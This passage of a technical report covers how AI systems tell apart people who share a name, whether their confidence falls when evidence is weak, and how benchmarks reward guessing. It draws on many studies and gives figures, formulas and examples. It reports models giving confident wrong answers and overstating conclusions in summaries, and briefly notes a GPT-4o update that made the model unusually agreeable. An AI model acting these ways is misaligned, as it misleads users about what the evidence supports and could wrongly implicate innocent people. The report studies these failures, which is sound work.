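| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75% | 88% |

The low scores in the first column look worse than they are, because Chen and Zhang counted abstention as a failure. On a larger set of 316 questions that gave only names, Sol abstained 96% of the time and was right whenever it answered. Qwen3-8B never abstained and was wrong a third of the time. Sol's behaviour is much safer for someone in Maria Keller's position.

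Five of the questions involved different people with identical names. The models got none of their 25 answers right from names alone, but got 24 right with descriptions. Qwen was right 94% of the time when it saw only the descriptions, but adding the names led it to merge ten pairs of people it had correctly told apart.

Chen and Zhang included only cases with independent evidence about both people. Their results show that current models can use identifying details, but a newspaper report that gives only an initial and an age contains few.

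### Listing, comparing and deciding

Database specialists call this task entity resolution. It means working out which records are about the same real person or thing. A system lists the candidates, compares their identifying details, and then chooses one or reports that it can't.

#### Listing the candidates

The list has to be broad, since later steps can't choose someone who isn't on it. *LEAD* (2025), which deals with scientific authors, says the most common method is to group everyone with the same surname and first initial. This is the right place to start, since it would put Maria, Martin and every other M. Keller in one group.

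A list of candidates broad enough to include most true matches can get long. In the Icelandic census records of *ICE-ID* (2025), the name Jón Jónsson appears 15,599 times. A method that combines name and parish lists about 97 candidates per record to include 97% of the true matches, and the other 3% are lost before the system compares anything. In the database from *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), over 300 entities have the label "Faculty of Law", one for each university, and a search by label may not return the right one at all.

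#### Comparing the details

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tests the comparison step on records that banks use to screen customers. It uses 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources, including sanctions lists and company registers, and professional analysts decided which pairs refer to the same person or company. One pair describes two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different national identity numbers and different fathers, but a rule-based matcher gave them a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

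The usual summary measure, F1, combines how many true matches a system finds with how many of its claimed matches are true. The rule-based matcher scored 91.3% and GPT-4o 99.0%. But a program that answered "same" every time would score 87%, because most of the pairs do match. The published error counts give a clearer picture of the harm to people like Maria Keller:

| Matcher | Different entities wrongly merged | True matches missed |
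|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 62% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 6% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 8% |

The rule-based matcher is designed to err towards merging so that analysts can review anything suspicious. This is reasonable if someone does the review, but dangerous if an AI system puts the result straight into an answer.

The instructions for the language models also favor a match. Missing fields don't count as evidence of a difference, and the default is a match unless the model finds a contradiction. Under this rule, "M. Keller, 44" in the newspaper matches Maria's entry in the directory, because an entry with no age can't contradict the report.

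The rule works on the benchmark because 77% of its pairs match. If ten people fit the newspaper report equally well, only one of them is a match. Even if GPT-4o kept the same error rates, a verdict of "same" would be right about 74% of the time, compared with 99% on the benchmark. The error rates would probably be higher, since the report gives the model so little to compare.

A system also needs to distinguish evidence that two things are related from evidence that they are the same. In an invented example from *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026), an AI agent reads a blog post about a partnership between Acme Cloud and Acme AI, Inc. and concludes that they are the same company. It then finds three more items that seem to confirm this, but all three trace back to one promotional announcement. A partnership is evidence that two companies are related, and if anything it suggests that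 they are separate. Likewise, an article about fraud at Maria Keller's firm would connect her to the case but would not show that she is the defendant.

#### Choosing, or reporting the ambiguity

*GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a database of facts drawn from a language model, lets the model match each new mention to an existing entity, mark it as new, or abstain. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that collects an expert's public writing, checks whether the expert's name is ambiguous before it gathers material. If the name could mean an economist or a basketball coach, for example, the user picks one. When no user is present, the program stops and prints the setting that would resolve the ambiguity.

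Checking which person the user means before pooling documents saves a program from having to separate documents about two people later. But this check doesn't help when the source is ambiguous. Even if it is clear which Maria Keller the user means, a newspaper's "M. Keller" could be someone else.

A system also has to recognise why its documents disagree. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) points out that ambiguous questions and incorrect documents need different treatment. If one page lists a conviction for M. Keller and another lists a clean record, both may be right, because they may describe different people with the same name. A system that assumes one page is unreliable will discard it and may attribute the remaining record to the wrong person.

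Some products routinely face this choice. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes a system that searches the web for negative news about a bank's customers and uses a language model to check whether each document is about the right person. The system relies partly on the model's general knowledge, which may help with a politician but is unlikely to include anything about a private accountant.

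### Scoring an answer over every plausible reading

Sometimes nobody can say which person the user meant, so an evaluator has no single right answer to compare with. Ding (2025), in *Variance-Bounded Evaluation of Entity-Centric AI Systems Without Ground Truth*, proposes scoring the answer over all the plausible interpretations. Each interpretation i gets a probability πᵢ, and a gain gᵢ of 1 if at least one of the system's results is about that entity and 0 otherwise. The expected success is

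ES = Σ πᵢ × gᵢ

and VB-Score subtracts a penalty for variability:

VB = ES − α × √(ES × (1 − ES))

The square root is the standard deviation of success for a randomly chosen user, and α sets the size of the penalty. Ding uses α = 0.5 by default.

Suppose a user asks about "Maria Keller" without a city, and three women fit with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| People the answer covers | Expected success | VB-Score (α = 0.5) |
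|---|---|---|
| The likeliest one | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| The two likeliest | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |
| Only the least likely | 0.1 | −0.05 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Scoring over several readings is a good idea because it gives a system credit for admitting that a name is ambiguous. The penalty is harder to defend because it depends only on the expected success, so it adds no information about the answer. For a single question, it changes the ranking of answers only when the expected success is very low, and the result is then absurd. In the table, an answer that helps one user in ten scores worse than one that helps nobody. The negative score also contradicts Ding's first theorem, which states that the score always lies between 0 and 1.

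The gain also measures only whether a result is about a person, not whether its facts are true of her. An answer that listed all three women but attributed the conviction to the wrong one would still score 1.

Ding tried the method on one model, GPT-4.1 mini, with ten questions from each of three existing benchmarks, none of which tests namesakes. On the Winograd sentences, which test whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, the model answered every question correctly but scored only 0.77. Ding takes this as a sign of inconsistency. But the writers intended each sentence to have only one correct reading, so the model may have lost marks for failing to satisfy the wrong ones.

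### Right person, right time, right scope, not withdrawn

Evidence can be about the right person and still be irrelevant to the claim. In *EVIDIAL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied interviews with people who may have depression. Benchmarks in this field compare a model's prediction, such as whether the person has trouble sleeping, with a score from a clinical questionnaire. Xu and colleagues asked whether the interview contained enough evidence for the prediction.

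They count a statement as evidence only if it passes four tests, which they illustrate with sleep:

| Test | Statement in the interview | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right subject | "My mother can't sleep at all" | Excluded, because it is about someone else |
| Right time window | "I had terrible insomnia in college" | Excluded, because the questionnaire asks about the recent past |
| Right scope | "I haven't been sleeping well this week" | Accepted, because it describes a sleep problem |
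| Not withdrawn | "Well, actually I meant last month" | Cancels the previous statement |

After these four statements, no evidence about the person's current sleep remains, even though bad sleep comes up several times in the interview. The scope test is stricter for a negative finding. One sleep problem is enough to show that a symptom is present, but to show that it is absent, the person must rule out every kind of sleep problem the questionnaire covers.

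The same tests apply to criminal records. The report has to be about Maria Keller, and it has to show a conviction, not just a charge, within the period the user asked about. It no longer counts as evidence if she successfully appeals the conviction or the newspaper corrects the report.

Xu and colleagues applied the tests to 2,744 combinations of a person and a symptom. The interview contained no evidence or only partial evidence in 82.8% of them. They then ran three lightweight models on 87 combinations with four kinds of prompt. Between 69.2% and 96.9% of the *correct* predictions lacked sufficient evidence, depending on the model and prompt.

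Asking for a decisive quotation didn't solve the problem. Telling models to abstain when the context was insufficient reduced the number of unsupported correct predictions, but the models then answered far fewer questions. Of their remaining correct predictions, 69% to 78% still lacked support.

These figures are alarming, but they don't show that the models ignored the evidence. Since 83% of all combinations lack sufficient evidence, a model that was right equally often with and without evidence would produce much the same result. The main problem is that the benchmarks test models on symptoms that the interviews barely cover. In one collection, 74% of the combinations had sufficient evidence, but in another only 2% did.

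The way Xu and colleagues measured sufficiency also inflates the figures somewhat. They combined the judgements of three language models, and under the combined judgements the evidence was never sufficient to show that a symptom was *absent*, so every correct "no" counted as unsupported. This can't fully explain the figures, because 76% of the combinations where the questionnaire recorded a symptom also lacked sufficient evidence. Two human annotators labelled 120 combinations, with a third to settle disagreements. Under their labels, an average of 79% of correct predictions lacked support, compared with 82% under the models' labels.

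The judges' results on the first test are more worrying for anyone who relies on automated checkers. Xu and colleagues edited evidence so that it concerned another person, and the three judges gave the expected verdict in only 2 of 33 attempts. They also did badly on edits to time, scope and withdrawal. Humans recovered the intended verdict in 80% to 92% of cases, depending on the type of edit. Faulty prompts and technical errors caused some of the judges' early failures, but the judges still fell far short after these were fixed. A checker like these could easily approve a report about the wrong Keller.

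### Choosing the wrong object first

In *Knowledization* (2026), Jiao, Ho and colleagues built a system that proposes claims about a scene and then puts each claim through a series of checks. The system first has to link the claim to the right objects. The paper calls this step grounding, but it corresponds to binding in this report. Later checks determine whether the available sensors could establish such a claim, whether the observations support it, and which source deserves the credit.

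The scenes were simple, with six objects each and five templates for claims. The templates could express all 177,760 target claims, and the system's shortlists of 32 claims per scene included 108,700 of them. The system linked only 30,749 to exactly the right objects. Jiao and colleagues report a success rate of 17.3% among proposed claims. Among the targets on the shortlists, the rate would be 28%, which is still poor. Picking one of six objects at random would be right 17% of the time, though claims involving two objects would be harder to guess.

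They conclude that later certification cannot repair a claim with the wrong referent. The Maria Keller example shows why. Once the system has wrongly decided that the defendant is Maria, it can still confirm that the court's register is reliable, that the register records a conviction, and that the answer cites the register correctly. All three checks succeed even though the record is about Martin.

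This is because this system's later stages don't re-examine who the claim is about. A check that went back to the defendant's date of birth could repair the error, which is a good reason to include one.

### How activations link a name to a fact

The tests so far use only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers can also examine its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer, and change them to see how this affects the answer.

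In a 2024 paper, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt gave models short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that a model adds a tag, called a binding identifier, to its activations for both "Alice" and "France", and a different tag to those for "Bob" and "Thailand". On this account, the model answers a question about Alice by retrieving the country that shares her tag. When they edited the activations to swap the tags, the model's answers tended to place Alice in Bangkok.

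Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, note that this work used only two or three pairs at a time. They tested longer lists on nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and found three ways in which a model retrieves the right partner:

- The *positional* mechanism remembers the place in the list, such as "the second pair".
- The *lexical* mechanism remembers the word in the question and looks for whatever goes with it.
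- The *reflexive* mechanism holds a pointer straight to the answer word.

Models need the third, though it seems redundant, because they read from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before "tea", so its activations for "Tim" can't contain anything about tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", it therefore needs another way to get from "tea" to "Tim".

To separate the mechanisms, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote pairs of texts for which each mechanism would lead to a different answer. In the first text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activations at the last token of the second text into the model while it processed the first.

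| Mechanism | What the copied activations carry | Resulting answer about Tim |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |

Without the swap, the model answers "tea". With it, the answer shows which mechanism was in control.

In lists of 20 groups, position largely determined the model's answer for groups at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour for groups in the middle. The positional signal there was blurred, and many of the answers that no single mechanism explained came from groups close to the one the signal pointed to. Models partly compensated with the other two mechanisms. A formula combining all three matched the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement, and it also worked when unrelated text separated the groups.

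All the names in these lists were different, so the experiments didn't test namesakes. If a prompt contains two people called Keller, a mechanism that searches for whatever goes with "Keller" could find details about either one. The model would have to rely more on position or other details, and position is least reliable in the middle of a long list. Twenty search results about various Kellers might therefore be an especially hard case.

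### Signals that a name is familiar

Models also carry signals about whether a name is familiar. In 2024 Javier Ferrando and colleagues found directions in the activations of Gemma 2 models that respond to films, cities, songs and athletes the model can recall facts about, and other directions that respond to ones it can't. Strengthening the second kind could make a chat model refuse questions about familiar names, and strengthening the first could make it invent details about unfamiliar ones.

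Researchers at Anthropic described a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model declines to answer by default, and a familiar name suppresses that default. They suggested that this can cause errors when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that other people had written.

A monitor based on such signals could warn users that a model has no stored knowledge of Maria Keller, the accountant. But the signals concern names, which different people can share. If a well-known novelist were also called Maria Keller, the signals might indicate that the name is familiar, and the model would be more likely to answer a question about the accountant using what it had learned about the novelist.

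### What looking inside adds

A behavioural test can show that a model mixes people up, but a correct answer doesn't show how the model found it. A model that relies on position and one that relies on the name may give the same answers on short lists but fail on different long ones. Researchers can tell the two apart by swapping activations, and can then predict where errors will appear. A tester who knows that a model is less reliable in the middle of a list can put people who share a name there.

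These methods need access to a model's activations, which outsiders rarely have for commercial products. The experiments mostly use short, artificial sentences, and nobody has yet shown that the methods can find a binding error in a long answer built from real web pages.

A model's activations also can't identify the person behind an ambiguous prompt. An experimenter might find that a model has linked "M. Keller, 44" to the fraud conviction, as the newspaper's sentence does. But the newspaper would have printed the same sentence if the defendant had been Maria instead of Martin. The same model computes the same activations from the same words, so they can't show which of the two stood trial.

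## Whether confidence falls when evidence is weak

The confidence ceiling of 0.668 calculated earlier for the newspaper report protects Maria Keller only if the system's confidence falls when its evidence is weak.

### Reading a model's confidence

Researchers read confidence in four main ways, and each has a drawback.

| Method | What it might show for the Keller answer | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
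| Ask for a number | The model writes "80% confident" | The number is generated text like any other, and may just be a conventional round figure |
| Read the token probabilities | The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.97 | Many products hide them, and they change with the wording of the question |
| Ask repeatedly | Seven of ten answers are "yes" | It costs ten times as much, and a model can repeat the same mistake |
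| Look for hedging words | "She was probably convicted" | Readers disagree about what the words mean |

The methods can give different results for the same answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) compared two of them by having a model classify 200 short market commentaries as optimistic, pessimistic, mixed or unclear. The probabilities that the model assigned to the possible phrases pointed to the right class 88.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the probabilities it wrote out when asked.

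### Calculating calibration error

For N answers, usually sorted into ten groups by confidence, the formula for expected calibration error is:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a system gives 20 answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 55% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.05 |

The error is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.21.

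Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness. For these 20 answers it is 0.60.

A system can have a calibration error of zero even if it gives every answer the same confidence. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) therefore adds the requirement that when the evidence for a question changes, confidence should change by as much as the chance of a right answer does. If a system identifies the defendant correctly 10% of the time from newspaper reports and 90% of the time from court registers, its confidence should rise by 80 percentage points when it finds the register.

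### Sufficient context and search agents

Much of the research on this question begins with *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The paper calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information to construct a plausible, definitive answer, even if that information is false. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The report on M. Keller is insufficient for much the same reason as the first sentence about Ali.

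Models abstained less once they had documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Some decline is appropriate, since documents make more questions answerable. But when the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that merely having documents may make a model more confident.

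The same study also found that the leading models were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases the model could answer from memory, or by combining partial information in the documents with what it remembered. Insufficient context is therefore a warning that an answer may be wrong, but a system that always abstained in such cases would lose many correct answers.

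An agent that can search again may do so instead of answering or abstaining. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, a benchmark for such agents that scores the evidence at each step. Evidence gets one point for being clear and one for being sufficient, and an agent should answer only when the evidence earns both. The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B and four search agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

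In 63.1% of runs, the untrained model answered without ever finding good evidence, compared with 35.3% for the trained agents. The opposite error, finding good evidence and never answering, rose from 3.0% to 8.5%. The trained agents were also less likely to answer at every level of evidence, so better searching alone doesn't explain the improvement.

SeekBench's "calibration error" measures how far an agent departs from answering only when it has good evidence, and doesn't use stated confidence. It fell only from 0.329 to 0.309. A language model labelled most of the evidence, and even when it labelled the evidence good, the trained agents' answers were right just 31.6% of the time, compared with 8.4% without supporting evidence.

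### Irrelevant passages and missing pieces

Irrelevant documents can make models more confident. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage that contained the answer, either alone or with two extra passages. The models' average stated confidence rose when the extra passages were irrelevant or on the same topic but unhelpful. Calibration worsened most when the extra passages supported a wrong answer, because the models made more mistakes but stayed about as confident.

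Li and colleagues found a similar effect with evidence that was relevant but incomplete. They used questions that need three paragraphs, each building on the one before, and replaced any missing paragraphs with unhelpful ones to keep the amount of text the same. They measured confidence from the probabilities of two options, "answer now" and "seek more information". With the first two paragraphs but not the third, an untrained model's average confidence was 0.71, although it was right only 6% of the time.

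One of the medical cases that shows the problem is a newborn with a swollen abdomen and green vomit. The right diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. The last column is for the same model after training to match its confidence to its success rate.

| Evidence shown | Right answers in ten attempts | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
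| History | 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and physical examination | 4 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Only the biopsy settles the diagnosis, but before training, the model's confidence was almost the same with or without it. A model could likewise be almost as confident without the deciding evidence if a search on Maria Keller found her firm's website, her professional directory entry and several articles about fraud, none of which identifies the defendant.

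A model's confidence can fall when evidence is weak. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, asked GPT-4.1 nano to choose between Alzheimer-type decline and depression in invented patients. For moderately clear Alzheimer cases, its average confidence was 85.0% with coherent evidence and 68.9% with important facts missing. With conflicting evidence, its average confidence was 72.8%, but only four of nine answers were right. Those nine answers came from three cases in three formats, so this overconfidence needs to be tested on more cases. For most other groups of cases, the model was always right and its confidence was too low.

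Nazzal also included cases whose evidence favoured neither diagnosis. The output correctly indicated every time that more information was needed, but the model's average confidence in its choice was between 64% and 71%, so a user who saw only the confidence score would have missed the warning.

Models that read images show more extreme failures. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models with the mammogram removed or replaced by a blank or unrelated image. The correct answer was then "none of the above", but the models' confidence in their answers stayed between about 90 and 100. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested how models responded to an assertion repeated without any reason for it. Models often changed their answers, but no model's average confidence moved by more than 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1.

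It isn't always a mistake for confidence to stay steady when evidence weakens. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that cutting a video from 18 frames to 6 changed a model's confidence by less than 6%, while the error rate among answers above any given confidence stayed about the same. The paper treats the steady confidence as a failure to track the evidence, but if six frames are enough to answer a question, losing two thirds of the frames should not cut confidence by two thirds.

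Systems also perform poorly when they can answer that the evidence is inconclusive. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no entry in a recent fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

### Guesses about a missing person

Sometimes a question doesn't identify its subject. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, took 142 factual questions and removed the main referent from each. For example, they changed "Geronimo" to "this chief" in a question about which tribe he led. They gave both versions of each question to five open models.

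The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. Only 5.7% of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or stated whom the model assumed the question was about.

Hedging gave readers little help. Models did not hedge 75.3% of their wrong answers. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference small enough to be chance. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%), but hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.56.

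Sadi and colleagues first had to correct 247 labels in their own scoring, because both raters had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers. The raters agreed so closely that their agreement score did not reveal the error. A benchmark with the same flaw would penalise a model for asking which Maria Keller the user meant.

### Does scoring teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests encourage models to guess when they are unsure, because a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention. They want to change how the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards are scored, and think adding new tests for hallucination won't be enough.

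If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points, then a guess with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average. This is positive only if p is above k/(1 + k). With no penalty for wrong answers, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1 point, guessing is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%, and with a penalty of 19 points, only if it is above 95%.

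*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that benchmarks encourage overconfidence when they give no credit for uncertainty, and names MMLU-Pro, GPQA and other well-known examples. It adds that people who rate answers during training often prefer fluent, confident ones, so models learn to produce them. If this is also a cause, changing the benchmarks would not fully solve the problem.

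Sadi and colleagues' results fit the argument, since the models guessed on two thirds of the incomplete questions and seldom marked their answers as guesses. But the experiment didn't compare models trained under different scoring rules, so it can't show that scoring caused the guessing.

SeekBench complicates Kalai and colleagues' argument. As a group, its trained agents answered without good evidence much less often than the untrained model, even though some had been rewarded for correct final answers and given nothing for abstaining. This is probably because an agent that can search again can get more reward by doing so than by guessing. The argument applies most directly to a model that must answer immediately or has run out of searches.

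Models can also abstain from answering when told to. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), experimenters told models how confident they had to be before answering. Whether a model abstained depended on both this instruction and its own confidence. When one model was 80% confident, it abstained about half the time even if the required level was only about 53.5%, so it abstained too readily. Instructions can thus change how readily a model guesses without new training, though they don't make its confidence accurate.

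### How often current models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines. The October and November figures below come from the firm's articles *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

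| Model | Published in 2026 | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

These rates are easy to mistake for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20. Its guessing rate is 50%, because it gave wrong answers to 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right, but only 25% of its answers (20 of 80) are wrong.

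The range from 59% to 4% among current models suggests that how much a model guesses depends largely on its developer's choices, since developers all compete on much the same leaderboards. Guessing can also be reduced without loss of knowledge. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol's rate without becoming less accurate.

But the test gives the models no sources, so it shows what they do when they can't recall an answer. A model that rarely guesses from memory might still be far too confident when its source is a newspaper report that gives no first name.

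### Summaries that claim too much

An answer can be overconfident without containing a false number or any statement of confidence. Suppose a trial finds that a drug reduced pain in 60 adults over six weeks, and a summary reads "The drug reduces pain." That claim also covers other people and longer periods, for which the trial gives much weaker evidence.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. Most models drew broader conclusions than the texts did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Developers have since replaced these models, so the figures show a kind of error to look for, but not how often current models make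 it.

None of the four methods of reading confidence would reliably catch this error. A model could be rightly certain that the paper reports less pain and still write the sentence too broadly. A checker has to compare the claim's scope with the source's, including the people studied, the period and qualifications such as "may".

### Recalibrating confidence

The simplest repair is to correct a model's confidence using held-out cases, meaning cases with known answers that played no part in its training. In the example with 20 answers, an operator who had checked them could report 70% whenever the system was 95% confident, and 50% whenever it was 75% or 55% confident. (Twenty answers are far too few to do this well.)

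This lowers the stated confidence to a realistic level, but doesn't help a user find the three wrong answers among the ten at 95%. All ten now carry 70%. Platt scaling, a common method that fits a smooth curve instead of separate groups, has the same limitation. To do better, Li and colleagues retrain the model:

1. Show it the same question with different subsets of the evidence.
2. Let it answer ten times from each subset, and record the share of right answers.
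3. Train it so that its probability of choosing "answer now" over "seek more information" matches that share.

The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B on the questions that need three paragraphs. The last column shows the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success rate as evidence is added, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Brier score (lower is better) | AUROC | Response to evidence |
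|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.197 | 0.752 | 0.356 |
| Platt scaling | 0.099 | 0.752 | 0.389 |
| Retrained | 0.078 | 0.828 | 0.666 |

Platt scaling halved the Brier score without changing the AUROC, because it can't improve the ranking of answers. Retraining improved both. However, the training target is whether the model's answer will be right, and the answer may be right because the model memorized it. High confidence after this training therefore doesn't mean the documents support the claim, so a system meant to give grounded answers still has to check for that support.

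Liu and colleagues trained models on about 2,000 examples to judge each passage before stating their confidence. This reduced calibration error by 10.9% on the kind of questions used in training and 8.0% on others. Their rule that the model should fall back on its internal knowledge when passages contradict each other is more doubtful. That may work for questions about a capital city, but the model probably has no internal knowledge of a private accountant, and the conflict is then a reason to look for the court register.

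### From words to probabilities

A model may divide its probability among several ways of putting the same thing. Dixon's semantic map deals with this by adding up phrases before calibrating them. In his example, a model reads a patient's record and assigns these probabilities:

| Phrase | Probability | State |
|---|---|---|
| "Urgent review" | 0.45 | Urgent |
| "Immediate escalation" | 0.15 | Urgent |
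| "Routine follow-up" | 0.25 | Routine |
| "Insufficient information" | 0.10 | Undecided |
| Anything else | 0.05 | None |

The probabilities of the urgent phrases add up to 0.60. If rewording the prompt changed them to 0.20 and 0.40, the most probable phrase would change but the total would not. The 0.60 is still only a probability of words, so a correction fitted on held-out cases converts the totals into probabilities of the states, perhaps 0.51 for urgent, 0.48 for routine and 0.01 for undecided. Whoever uses this method has to choose the states and the grouping of phrases in advance, because otherwise they could adjust both until the results looked good.

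Dixon tested this on simulated cases whose correct probabilities were known exactly. Before calibration, two small OpenAI models' uncertainty about their words had almost no correlation (−0.001) with the uncertainty they should have had about the states. After calibration, the correlation was 0.742. The method also draws a region around each estimate that should contain the correct probabilities 90% of the time. On new cases, the regions contained them 94% of the time for one model and 90% for the other.

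The order of the prompt still affected the result. Ordinary paraphrases left the result within a preset margin in 93.8% and 100% of cases, but placing the evidence before the definitions of the states reduced these rates to 70.8% and 81.3%. *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), a companion paper, describes a case in which the raw probabilities strongly favoured the wrong state and calibration only partly corrected them. To use the map for criminal records, an operator would need many past cases with confirmed identities, including plenty involving people with common names.

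### Withholding answers

Once confidence scores are reasonably accurate, a system can withhold answers that score below a threshold. In the example with 20 answers, a threshold of 90% leaves ten, seven of them right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but the user loses five of the twelve right answers.

Li and colleagues' retrained model also had to leave most questions from the US medical licensing exam unanswered to reach high accuracy. When it answered only the 10% of questions it was most confident about, 99.1% of its answers were right. When it answered half, 74.0% were right. The confidence threshold for answering depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a false accusation against Maria Keller is 19 times as bad as a correct one is useful, the threshold is 95%, and the system should withhold the accusation even after a matching date of birth has raised the probability to 93%.

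Joren and colleagues trained a simple formula to predict wrong answers from the model's confidence and a label for whether the context was sufficient. When the system answered about 70% of questions, using both signals raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on one dataset by over five points compared with using confidence alone. For the open model Gemma 27B on a harder dataset, adding the label did not help.

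A threshold can also decide when to search, but confidence may be least informative where searching helps most. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) compares three sets of medical questions:

| Questions | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedQA | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
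| MedXpertQA | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

On the hardest set, a system that searched only when its confidence was low would have chosen when to search almost at random. Searching every time is safer for obscure facts, including most facts about private people.

Operators can also set thresholds on retrieved passages. They collect held-out questions, note how the retriever scores the passages that contain the answers, and choose a cut-off that 90% of those passages would pass. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) explains that in practice the right passage may be kept less than 90% of the time, because the retriever returns only a fixed number of passages, such as ten, and may leave it out. If the court register comes eleventh in the search for Maria Keller, no cut-off applied to the first ten results can recover it.

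## Names whose referents change over time

An operator who fits a confidence threshold to a model assumes that the model's name will keep referring to the same model. Many claims depend on a similar assumption. Even if only one thing has a name at any given time, the name can refer to something else next month, and someone who reads the claim then may not notice the change.

### Bound and unbound claims

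Ristea and Mavroudis call their mapping from identifiers to things a resolution, r. What it returns for an identifier i, such as a model name or a web address, can depend on the circumstances c in which someone uses the identifier, such as the date or the country. The resolution is stable for i over a context C if it always returns the same thing s:

r(i; c) = s for every c in C

A claim is bound if its identifier leads to the same thing throughout the context in which people will use the claim. Otherwise it is unbound.

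A claim about a model can be true even if it doesn't identify the version tested. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout. Suppose that shortly before the update, a researcher had measured how often GPT-4o corrected users' mistakes. The measurement might be right about the version tested, but someone reading it the week of the update couldn't know whether it described the model they were using. If they repeated the test and got a different result, they couldn't tell from the name alone whether the original was wrong, their method differed, or the model had changed.

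### What OpenAI's fingerprints show

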